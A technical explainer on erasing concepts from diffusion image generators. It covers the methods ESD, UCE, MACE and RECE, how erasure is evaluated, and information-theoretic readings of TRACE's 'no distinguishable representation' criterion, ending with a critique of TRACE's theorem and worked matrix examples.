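# Complete concept erasure in image generators: what it means for no distinguishable representation to remain at any step

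## How diffusion models draw a concept and how it is erased

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Much of the work on concept erasure uses Stable Diffusion, which researchers from CompVis, Stability AI and LAION released in 2022. The model was trained on images scraped from the web, so it can produce images that some people object to, such as new pictures in the style of a living painter. Concept erasure modifies a trained image generator so that it stops producing one chosen thing, the target concept, but keeps its other abilities. The target may be an object (cats, churches), a person, a style such as Van Gogh's, or a kind of content.

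Retraining a model on cleaned data takes a lot of computing. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* puts the original training at 150,000 hours on graphics processors. A filter on the output takes little, but anyone who has downloaded the model can switch it off. Changing the finished model's weights, the numbers that the network learned in training, avoids both problems, and from 2023 on researchers proposed many ways to do it. It is less clear how thorough the change has to be. A 2025 paper called TRACE set a strong standard, under which erasure is complete only if the model has "no distinguishable representation" of the concept throughout generation. Most methods aim only to keep the concept out of the pictures.

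### From noise to picture

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the training recipe that the later models build on. Take a training image $x_0$, pick a step number $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, draw a sheet of Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size as the image, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

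Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. With Ho and colleagues' settings, the image at step 1,000 keeps about 0.6% of its original strength, so $x_t$ is noise for all practical purposes. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to work out which noise went in. Training lowers the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\varepsilon,t}\big[\,\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\,\big]$$

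where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $\theta$ stands for its weights, the double bars with the square mean the sum of squared differences, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, noises and step numbers. The loss is still the standard one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives it in the same form and adds that predicting the noise is mathematically equivalent to predicting the clean image, since the mixing formula converts one into the other. Every noise prediction therefore amounts to a guess at the finished picture.

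The guess is blurry at first. No network could recover the exact noise from a single noisy image, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the best answer under this loss is an average over all the noises that could have produced the input. When the input is nearly pure noise, it could have come from a huge number of pictures, and the prediction blends them.

Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise $x_T$ (with $T$ = 1,000) and repeats

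$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

until it reaches $x_0$. The number $\alpha_t$ is the preset amount for this one step ($\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all of them up to $t$), $z$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ its strength. The factor in front of the prediction never exceeds about 0.02 in this setting, so a single denoising step removes only a sliver of the noise that the network has found, and then the network looks again. The whole sequence from noise to image is the trajectory. Ho and colleagues went through all 1,000 steps. Later samplers take bigger strides, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022) recommends 50 for Stable Diffusion. With 15 steps, its example of an astronaut on a horse keeps the same layout, but the suit and the shape of the horse come out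 wrong.

### Where the words come in

Running diffusion on full-size images is slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained two separate networks, an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that restores it, and then ran the diffusion on the compressed version. In Stable Diffusion, an image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each place, which reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The compressed, partly noisy image the model works on is called the latent, written $z_t$.

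Stable Diffusion encodes the prompt separately, using the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion's developers left this encoder unchanged. It turns any prompt into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, called the text embedding, $c$. The noise predictor takes $c$ as an additional input and is written $\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, with the same loss as before.

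Inside the predictor, which is a network of a type called a U-Net, the text meets the image in the cross-attention layers. Each such layer computes queries, keys and values:

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,c, \qquad V = W_V\,c$$

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The three $W$ are learned matrices, $\varphi(z_t)$ is the layer's current description of the latent with one vector for each location, and $d$ is the length of a query. Each location has a query, and each word has a key and a value that carries the visual information the word contributes. The softmax converts the match between a location's query and each word's key into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the values in those proportions. The weights for one word across all locations form its attention map. These maps follow the structure of the image closely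 and differ from step to step, as *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023) describes. The keys and values stay the same because the text embedding and the matrices do not change during generation, so editing $W_K$ or $W_V$ alters what a word contributes at all 50 steps.

One more formula is needed, because several erasure methods turn it around. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed to run the predictor twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and to exaggerate the difference:

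$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The denoising step uses the guided prediction $\tilde\varepsilon$ in place of the plain one. The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt pulls the latent, and the guidance scale $s$ sets how strongly. At $s=1$ the formula gives the plain prediction; Stable Diffusion's usual setting is 7.5. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight $w=s-1$.) The model can handle an empty prompt because its developers dropped the text from 10% of the examples in the later part of training.

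For the prompt "a photo of a cat", the text encoder receives the five words with a marker before and after them, and padding fills the remaining 70 positions. The vector it computes for each position also depends on the earlier positions, so the vectors after "cat" carry some information about the cat too. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *MACE* when they replaced the vector for "puppy" with the one for the end marker and the model still drew a puppy.

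The model then starts from a random latent, four 64 by 64 layers of numbers that don't yet depict a cat. At each step, the U-Net predicts the noise with and without the prompt, the guidance formula combines the two predictions, and the sampler removes part of the predicted noise. For portraits, Lu and colleagues describe an early phase in which the latent moves towards a generic face, then a turning point after which one identity settles and the details fill in. A cat presumably develops the same way, from a vague animal shape to a particular tabby. After about 50 steps, the decoder turns the final latent into a picture.

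The concept of a cat is spread across several components of the model. The text encoder represents the word, cross-attention ties it to visual features, and the remaining layers produce much of the image. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which had "car" in its prompt. They found that the contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, while that of self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to each other, did not. An erasure method can therefore intervene at several places, with different effects.

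### Ways of erasing

The same paper introduced ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, one of the methods with which the field began. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains a second copy so that its prediction for the target's name matches

$$\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

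This is the guidance formula with a negative scale. With $\eta$ at 0, the name would act like an empty prompt; at the usual value of 1, it pushes the latent away from the concept. Training takes 1,000 updates and needs no outside images, since the model generates its own partly denoised latents. One variant, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers. It suits styles because it removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and mostly preserves those of other painters. The other variant, ESD-u, changes everything except cross-attention. It acts whether or not the prompt names Van Gogh, and also removes some of his traits from other artists' styles.

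Fine-tuning of this kind takes many small updates. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, showed that a single calculation can do the work. Their method, UCE, looks for a new matrix $W$ to replace each $W_K$ and $W_V$:

$$\min_W\ \sum_{\text{erase}}\|W a - W_0\,n\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{\text{keep}}\|W b - W_0\,b\|^2$$

$W_0$ is the original matrix. The first sum runs over the concepts to erase and penalizes any difference between the keys and values that each target's embedding $a$ now yields and those that the embedding $n$ of a neutral word originally yielded. For an artist's name, the neutral word is "art". The second sum runs over the concepts to preserve and penalizes any change in the keys and values of each embedding $b$. Because this is a least-squares problem, an exact formula solves it in under a minute, so the field calls this approach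 closed-form editing. UCE can erase up to 100 artists at once with little harm to general quality. Erasing 500 severely damages the model, lowering its score for matching ordinary captions from 31.3 to 21.1.

MACE combines the two approaches. Lu and colleagues first use a closed-form edit to remove traces of the target from the words around it. They then train a small adapter for each concept (a LoRA, a pair of thin matrices added to a large one) that lowers the target word's attention in the regions where the object appears. A further closed-form step merges up to 100 of these adapters. The researchers concentrate the training on later denoising steps and leave the early ones mostly alone because, they argue, erasing one celebrity named Bill would otherwise disturb every other Bill.

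A third group of methods responds to the discovery that unusual prompts could bring erased concepts back. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that after a UCE edit the target's name produced unrelated pictures, but certain other embeddings still produced the concept. Their method, RECE, repeatedly computes such embeddings and applies the UCE edit to them, which takes about three seconds in total. A penalty keeps the embeddings small, because an early version without it damaged unrelated images. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, had already trained a lightweight add-on against prompts learned to bring the concept back. AdvUnlearn, from 2024, alternates between finding prompts that defeat the erasure and training against them, and mainly modifies the text encoder. STEREO, from the same year, first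 finds a varied set of such prompts, then erases the concept once against the whole set.

Two further methods come from general machine unlearning. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to increase the training loss on images of the target, which makes the model worse at predicting the noise in them. This objective doesn't specify what the model should draw instead, and it can damage other concepts that depend on the same weights. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the target, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights.

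Steering at generation time leaves the model's weights unchanged. Safe Latent Diffusion steers the guidance away from the unwanted concept at each step, and SAFREE removes the corresponding directions from the text embedding before it reaches the U-Net. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* that a user who runs the model on their own machine can disable the extra module.

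Methods from 2026 still build on the ideas of 2023 but apply them to larger models. *Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) reports that closed-form edits are less effective on Stable Diffusion XL, whose key and value matrices hold 340 million numbers, compared with 19 million in version 1.5. Its method, SPACE, adds a penalty that sets 80 to 90% of those numbers to zero. CLIP still recognised Van Gogh's style in 72% of the relevant images after SPACE, compared with 86% after a UCE edit. Erasing Van Gogh alone with SPACE also cut the recognition of Picasso from 100% to 58%. Oddly, erasing Monet along with Van Gogh cut it only to 92%.

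Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, ask which words to erase. Their method, PARSE, uses the bracket from the guidance formula to measure how each word in the encoder's vocabulary steers the denoising, and groups the words that steer it as the target does. Some of these methods do not work on image generators that don't use diffusion. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) rules out MACE for autoregressive generators, which produce an image piece by piece, because MACE needs a denoising schedule.

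### How researchers check the result

Researchers usually test erasure on finished images. Gandikota and colleagues established the method for objects in the ESD paper. They erased ten easily recognised classes, each in a separate model, generated 500 images per class from the prompt "an image of a [class name]", and classified the images with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The UCE paper repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier assigned to the class in the prompt.

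| Class | Original model | After ESD-u | After UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player (erased) | 15.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Church (erased) | 73.8 | 54.2 | 8.4 |
| Garbage truck (erased) | 85.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| Parachute (erased) | 98.0 | 23.8 | 1.4 |
| French horn (erased) | 99.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten erased classes | 78.2 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| Average of the classes not erased | 78.2 | 63.2 | 79.8 |

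The last row measures specificity, or how closely an edited model behaves like the original on everything except the target. UCE does well on this measure. ESD-u's wider reach lowers its specificity, most of all with the French horn, whose removal reduced the accuracy of the other nine classes from 75.8% to 49.4%.

Styles are harder to score by machine, so the ESD paper used human raters. Thirteen participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works. The unedited model's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by similar artists (3.16). With ESD-x, the imitations' average fell to 1.12.

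To test unrelated prompts, researchers usually generate images from captions in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The CLIP score measures how well each image fits its caption, and FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set. Lu and colleagues divided the requirements for erasure into efficacy (the target's name no longer produces the concept), generality (its synonyms don't either) and specificity (unrelated concepts are preserved). Recent work adds robustness to hostile prompts, and Saha and colleagues combine robustness and FID into one number, but all of these criteria assess only the model's outputs.

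Some of the gaps come from the classifier. It recognised only 15.6% of the original model's cassette players, so a score of zero after erasure is weaker evidence of erasure for cassette players than for the French horn. It can also label an image differently when a characteristic part of the object is missing. Gandikota and colleagues show cases in which ESD removed the crosses from churches or the ribs from parachutes but left the rest of the object.

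Even a perfect classifier would leave the test's other gaps. The test covers only a few of the possible prompts, and RECE starts from embeddings that still evoke the target when its name no longer does. The test also doesn't measure the 50 or so latents produced before the final picture, or the activations, which are the numbers inside the network at each layer and step. A model can score zero whether it has lost the means to draw a cat (removal) or only the word "cat" has stopped producing one (suppression).

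## What "no distinguishable representation" requires

Carter (2025) wrote in *TRACE* that complete erasure would mean the model has "no distinguishable representation" of the target word "throughout its generation process". By Carter's definition, a model knows the word "cat" if adding it to a prompt significantly changes the distribution of images, meaning which pictures the model produces from different starting noises and how often. If replacing "cat" with a neutral placeholder such as "object" would give about the same distribution, the model "effectively does not know or cannot represent" the word.

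Carter then states two formal conditions. Let $M_\theta(x_0\mid p)$ be the distribution of finished images that the original model produces for a prompt $p$, and let $M_{\theta'}$ be the corresponding distribution for the edited model. Let $p_u$ be the prompt $p$ with the target word $w$ replaced by a neutral word $u$.

$$\text{Efficacy:}\quad M_{\theta'}(x_0\mid p)\approx M_\theta(x_0\mid p_u)\quad\text{for every prompt } p \text{ that contains } w$$

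$$\text{Specificity:}\quad M_{\theta'}(x_0\mid q)\approx M_\theta(x_0\mid q)\quad\text{for every unrelated prompt } q$$

If the target is "cat" and the neutral word is "object", the edited model has to treat "a cat on a sofa" as the original treated "an object on a sofa", and it has to draw unrelated subjects, such as churches, as before. Both comparisons are with the original model, so an edit that turned every picture grey would fail. It would make "cat" and "object" equivalent, but the original model didn't draw plain grey for "object".

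Whether an edited model satisfies the efficacy condition depends on the neutral word. Carter allows a special token with no meaning, a generic word, or a word far from the target in meaning, and TRACE uses the marker that ends a prompt. The original model draws different things for each of these, so the same edited model can satisfy the condition for "object" and fail it for the end marker. With "animal" as the neutral word, the edited model could satisfy the condition and still draw cats, because the original model sometimes draws a cat for "an animal".

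*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) instead requires that a prompt for the target have zero probability of producing an image of it. This is stricter about removing cats, but it allows anything else in their place, including grey rectangles. Sampling also can't confirm that the probability is zero. If 500 images contain no cat, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.6%.

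Carter's conditions also leave out some prompts that evoke the target without naming it, such as "a small whiskered pet that purrs" for a cat. This prompt has no target word to replace with "object", so the efficacy condition doesn't apply, and it isn't an unrelated prompt either. Carter's experiments go a little further than the definition, since they include plurals and synonyms such as "kittens".

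In other respects the experiments test less than the definition requires. For objects, Carter ran the usual ResNet-50 test with 200 prompts per class, and accuracy fell to almost zero for most classes. But the classifier only checks whether each image shows the erased object, while the efficacy condition compares two distributions of images. According to Carter, TRACE's images for "a photo of a cat" look like plausible photos of an empty scene or a different animal. Low accuracy doesn't show that the original model produces the same mix of images for the neutral word.

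A larger problem is that both conditions concern only $x_0$, the finished image, whereas the sentence about representation concerns the inside of the model during generation. Suppose we leave the original model's weights alone and add one line of code that changes "cat" to "object" in every prompt. This meets the efficacy condition exactly and leaves unrelated prompts unchanged, but it is pure suppression, since the network can still do everything it could before. Editing the weights to give the two words the same vector in the text encoder's vocabulary has the same effect. Even TRACE's main theorem, which concerns edits that make a name equivalent to a neutral word, reaches a conclusion about the distribution of images.

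### Five versions of the criterion

There are other possible readings besides these two. With "cat" as the target, five versions of increasing reach are:

- Name-level erasure: the word "cat" has no more effect on the images than the neutral word.
- Text-level erasure: no text makes the model draw a cat.
- Input-level erasure: no input of any kind does, whether text, starting noise or an unfinished picture.
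- Activation-level erasure: the activations at every denoising step carry no information about cats.
- Training-level erasure: no small amount of further training makes the model draw cats again.

Carter's efficacy condition describes name-level erasure, while the sentence about representation describes activation-level erasure. *VisualErase* (2026) observes that many methods treat erasure as redirecting what the model generates for text related to the target.

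Some levels of erasure imply others. Text is one kind of input, so input-level erasure implies text-level erasure. If "a small amount of training" can also mean none, training-level erasure implies input-level erasure. Text-level erasure implies most of name-level erasure, because the name no longer produces cats, but the pictures it produces might still differ from those for the neutral word.

None of these implications holds in reverse. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. After a UCE edit, a classifier found the target in 4.4% of the images when the prompt used its name. The rate was about a quarter with specially chosen wording and about 70% with embeddings that need not correspond to any words. The task-vector method resisted both kinds of search much better, but a model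 edited that way still filled in a recognizable *Starry Night* when given part of the painting.

Input-level erasure needs a limit, however, because an input can already contain the concept. Any working diffusion model will return a cat if it is given an almost finished picture of a cat with one denoising step to go. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) makes a milder version of this point about tests that start from a reference picture, whose latent "inherently preserves concept-related information". The test with partial pictures in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* has the same difficulty. The classifier was applied to the whole picture, including the part the researchers had supplied, and it recognised the concept in more than 60% of the images for every method, including gradient ascent, which had damaged the model's other abilities the most. A sensible version of input-level erasure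 covers only inputs that don't already show the concept, but it isn't obvious whether a faint or partial picture counts as showing it.

Input-level erasure doesn't imply activation-level erasure either. A model could have an extra layer that detects a cat forming in the latent and turns it into a dog. No input would produce a cat, but the activations before that layer would still differ when a cat was forming, because the layer relies on that difference to detect it. This model would also lack training-level erasure, since a few updates could disable the layer.

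The find-and-replace model is the opposite case. Its activations for "cat" and "object" are identical at every step, so it achieves activation-level erasure on these prompts. But it still draws a cat for "kitten", and a little training could reconnect the word "cat" to its ability to draw one. How much information the activations carry depends on the set of prompts. If the set covers every way of asking for a cat, and unrelated prompts don't produce cats, activation-level erasure implies text-level erasure. This follows from the data-processing inequality, discussed below. Even then, it doesn't imply training-level erasure, because a longer find-and-replace list would achieve activation-level erasure without removing the model's ability to draw cats.

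Training-level erasure also does not imply activation-level erasure. If we replaced all the U-Net's weights with random numbers, a small amount of training would not bring cats back, but the text encoder would still map "cat" to a distinct vector.

*Erased but Recoverable* (2026) calls suppression that lasts through later fine-tuning "erasure persistence" and notes that it has received little attention in existing methods. If the later training is unrelated to cats, this is a more modest goal than training-level erasure. It is hard to say how much training counts as small, because even a model never trained on cats could learn to draw them.

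### Distinguishable by whom?

Whether two things are distinguishable depends on who is looking. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages. They contain full information about the sender's plans, but a reader with limited computing power can't use it. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors. Let $C$ be 1 if the prompt names the cat and 0 if it has the neutral word instead, and let $A$ be the activations. The usable information is the amount by which the activations lower the loss of the best predictor in the family:

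$$I_{\mathcal V}(A\to C)=\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f(C)\big]-\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f(C\mid A)\big]$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this becomes Shannon's mutual information $I(A;C)$. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) calls a representation guarded with respect to a family of predictors if $I_{\mathcal V}$ is below a small $\varepsilon$. Researchers developed these definitions mainly for language models, often to keep gender out of a classifier's decisions, but they apply to any activations.

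The mildest of them is linear guardedness, in which the predictors can only compute weighted sums of the activations. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, define it as the case in which no such predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function. They proved that this holds exactly when the average activations are the same with and without the concept:

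$$\mathbb E[A\mid C=1]=\mathbb E[A\mid C=0]$$

One direction of the proof shows that if both classes have the same average, a linear predictor can do no better than giving the same answer every time. Its average output for a class equals its output for the average member of that class, and with a convex loss, spreading the outputs around their average cannot lower the expected loss. The LEACE method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible linear adjustment. Belrose and colleagues applied it to every layer of a language model in turn, which comes close to the "throughout" in Carter's sentence.

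Two sets of activations can have the same average and still be distinguishable. Ravfogel and colleagues describe data in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. Suppose the activations for "cat" lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for the neutral word at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally often. Both averages are (0, 0), so the concept is linearly guarded. Yet the product of the two coordinates is 1 for "cat" and −1 for the neutral word, which identifies the prompt every time. Even a straight line can classify three of the four clusters correctly by separating one from the rest, because linear guardedness limits the expected loss and not the accuracy. A diffusion model's layers are nonlinear, so a later layer could use information that a linear probe on an earlier layer misses.

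LEACE also has practical weaknesses. It guarantees equal averages only on the data used to compute the adjustment. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to four vision models' embeddings of face photographs, and in all four the erased attribute remained readable within subgroups. For cats, this would mean that the averages match over all scenes while indoor scenes with a cat still differ from those without one. He and colleagues also proved that this is partly unavoidable. If two attributes tend to occur together, as cats and indoor scenes presumably do, equalizing the averages for the first both overall and within the subgroups removes the whole linear signal for the second.

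Nonlinear guardedness closes these gaps in principle. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) aim for statistical independence, meaning that the whole distribution of activations is the same with and without the concept. They found that earlier nonlinear methods left gender partly readable to other nonlinear classifiers. Some of these methods map the representation into a richer space and erase the concept linearly there, which protects only against predictors that are linear in that space.

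Independence is the same thing as zero mutual information, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure in this way. Random activations would satisfy the definition trivially, as the paper points out, so it has to come with a requirement about what survives. In Carter's version, specificity does that job. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, which Carter co-wrote, apply mutual information to image generators, but to the images and not the activations. With $X$ for the image, they require

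$$P(X\mid C=1)=P(X\mid C=0),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad I(C;X)=0$$

The two sets of prompts have to match in everything except the target's name. Otherwise the condition would require "a cat on a sofa" to produce the same pictures as "a church at night". $I(C;X)$ describes only the prompts in the comparison, so zero information doesn't protect against every rewording of the prompt, although Fu and colleagues argue that it does. For example, the find-and-replace model has zero information for "cat" against "object" and still draws kittens.

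### What the images reveal and what the activations reveal

The data-processing inequality connects the two. It states that no computation on a set of data can increase the data's mutual information with something else. In a diffusion model, the prompt affects the activations, the activations determine the image, and a detector classifies the image. If $A$ now stands for all the activations and latents of a run taken together, and $D$ for the detector's verdict, then

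$$I(C;D)\;\le\;I(C;X)\;\le\;I(C;A)$$

Activations with no information about the prompt therefore guarantee images with none, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Suppose that after erasure the target's name still produces a cat in 2% of images, the neutral word never does, and someone chooses between the two prompts by tossing a coin. An observer who sees nothing lacks exactly 1 bit of information about the prompt. Write $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ for the uncertainty of an event with probability $p$. Cats appear in 1% of all images, so the verdict carries

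$$I(C;D)=h(0.01)-\tfrac12 h(0.02)-\tfrac12 h(0)\approx 0.081-0.071=0.01\text{ bit}$$

One image in a hundred shows a cat and so identifies the prompt, and each of the other 99 leaves the odds between the two prompts at about 49.5 to 50.5. A probe on the activations might still identify the prompt 99% of the time. That alone would prove that the activations carry at least $1-h(0.01)\approx 0.92$ bit. If the activations for the two prompts never coincide, they carry the full bit. A model can therefore look almost perfectly erased in an output test while its activations keep nearly all the information about the prompt.

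The 0.01 bit measures only how much the detector's verdict reveals about the prompt, and the picture can reveal more. If the model draws an empty sofa for "cat" and a vase for "object", the images reveal the prompt even though the detector finds no cat in either. A small amount of information can also matter in practice, because someone who generates 50 images with the target's name has a 64% chance of getting at least one cat.

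Fu and colleagues give a formula that bounds the leaked information using the error rate of the best possible detector. The formula as printed can't be right, because it gives zero for a perfect detector, when the leak is greatest. If two prompts are equally likely and the best detector's error rate is $e$, the leaked information is between $1-h(e)$ and $1-2e$ bits. In the example, the best guess from the verdict is wrong 49% of the time, so the leak is between 0.0003 and 0.02 bits.

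The inequality applies to all the activations together, so a test that probes one layer at a time can miss information about the prompt. If the two coordinates of the four-cluster example sit in different layers, neither layer alone carries any information about the prompt, but together they carry the full bit.

The inequality also fails for restricted families of predictors. Xu and colleagues show this with the encrypted messages, where decryption is a computation that makes unusable information usable. So if a linear probe finds no trace of a concept at one denoising step, the concept may still be detectable at later steps or in the picture.

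### Why the standard needs a baseline

Requiring that no possible observer could extract any information about the concept is too strict, because even an untrained network would fail. If a network with random weights is given a picture of a cat and then a picture of a dog, its activations differ because the pictures do, although the network has learned nothing about either animal.

Such differences can even be useful. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports that the layers of an untrained network helped to classify images of handwritten digits. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022), a linear classifier using only features from untrained networks sorted photographs into 1,000 classes with 10.3% accuracy, compared with 3.4% for a classifier using raw pixels and 0.1% for guessing. Untrained networks are much worse at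 predicting which images people judge to be similar. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that their accuracy was 35.2%, barely above the chance level of 33.3%, while trained networks reached 43.8%. *TINA+* (2026) reports that even a randomly initialized diffusion model can retrace the coarse structure of a picture.

The same problem arises with words. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that in standard language models two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. Two prompts would share a state only if someone deliberately engineered it, for example by giving two words exactly the same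 vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from internal states to the model's output probabilities. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is a similar network, so ordinary fine-tuning would probably never make its vectors for "cat" and "object" identical.

Mutual information ignores the size of a difference, so by that measure almost every network represents almost every word. If the activations for two equally likely prompts differ only in the tenth decimal place, but always in the same way, an observer with unlimited precision and computing power can still tell which prompt was used, and the mutual information is a full bit.

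Researchers who use probes have long dealt with this by comparing trained networks with randomized ones. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) looked for a model of the board inside a network trained on the game Othello. It found that probes also beat chance on a randomized copy, and treated the difference between the two networks as the result that matters. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measure how much of a layer's input a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. They subtract the score for random weights from the score for trained weights and attribute the remainder to learning.

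For erasure, random weights would be too strict a baseline. A model that has learned about dogs, fur and whiskers can tell a cat from a dog better than a random network can, even if it has never seen a cat. To bring it down to the random network's level, an edit would have to damage those other concepts and so violate specificity. A fairer comparison is a model that never learned the target. One way to write the weaker standard is

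$$I_{\mathcal V}(A_{\text{edited}}\to C)\;\le\;I_{\mathcal V}(A_{\text{reference}}\to C)+\varepsilon$$

with the same inputs and the same family of probes on both sides, and with $A$ covering every denoising step. Anyone who claims complete erasure in this sense has to state four things: the inputs, the probes, the reference model and the tolerance $\varepsilon$. A separate vector for "cat" in the text encoder then no longer counts against the edit by itself. The encoder gives a made-up word vectors of its own too, and nobody would conclude that the model can represent whatever the word stands for.

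## Making the concept's name equivalent to a neutral word

The main theorem in TRACE concerns an edit that would make "cat" work exactly like "object". Let $e_w$ be the target word's vector in the text embedding and $e_u$ the neutral word's. In Theorem 3.1, Carter assumes that someone has edited the key and value matrices, written $W'_K$ and $W'_V$ after the edit, so that the two words get the same keys and the same values:

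$$W'_K\,(e_w-e_u)=0,\qquad W'_V\,(e_w-e_u)=0$$

This has to hold in every cross-attention layer, at every denoising step and in every head (a layer runs several attention calculations side by side, and each is a head). Carter concludes that for any prompt $p$ with the target in it,

$$M_{\theta'}(x_0\mid p)=M_\theta(x_0\mid p_u)$$

This states the efficacy condition as an equality. It would reduce the behaviour of a large network over 50 steps to a few linear equations that a computer can solve in seconds.

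### The proof and its gap

Carter only outlines the proof, but the details are easy to fill in. Suppose the edited model gets the prompt "the cat on the sofa", the original model gets "the object on the sofa", and both start from the same noise. The U-Net's first layers don't take the text as input, so they produce the same numbers in both models. The queries in the first cross-attention layer are computed from those numbers, so they match too. If the keys and values also match, so do the attention weights and the layer's output. The same reasoning applies to the remaining layers, so the two noise predictions are equal. Both samplers then remove the same noise, and the next step starts from the same latent in both models. This repeats at every step, so the final images are identical. Since this holds for every starting noise, the two models' image distributions match.

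The assumption that the keys and values agree is bigger than it looks. A prompt has 77 positions, and the proof needs agreement at all of them. Write $c_i$ for the vectors of "the cat on the sofa" and $n_i$ for those of "the object on the sofa". The proof needs

$$W'_K c_i = W_K n_i,\qquad W'_V c_i = W_V n_i\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,77$$

and it needs unchanged keys and values for the empty prompt, which the guidance formula also uses. Carter's equations cover only the target's own position. They also compare the two words only within the edited model, while the conclusion is about the original model. Setting every key and value matrix to zero would satisfy them, because both words would then give zeros, but the model would ignore its prompts altogether. So the theorem is false as stated and true with the longer condition.

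### Two edits worked by hand

Carter gives two formulas for the edit, and a small example shows that they do different things. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, $W$ is the identity matrix (which leaves every vector unchanged), the target is $e_w=(1,0)$, and the neutral word is $e_u=(0.6,0.8)$. The edited matrix should map both vectors to $(0.6,0.8)$.

TRACE's algorithm uses the first formula:

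$$\Delta W=(We_u-We_w)\frac{e_w^\top}{\|e_w\|^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.4\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The target now goes to (0.6, 0.8), as intended. But the neutral word goes to (0.36, 1.28), so the two words don't match in the edited model. The formula moves every other vector in the same direction as it moves the target, in proportion to that vector's overlap with the target. The neutral word's overlap is 0.6, so it moves 60% as far as the target.

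Proposition 3.2 has the second formula. With $d=e_w-e_u=(0.4,-0.8)$, it removes the direction in which the two words differ:

$$\Delta W=-\frac{W\,d\,d^\top}{\|d\|^2},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.4&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

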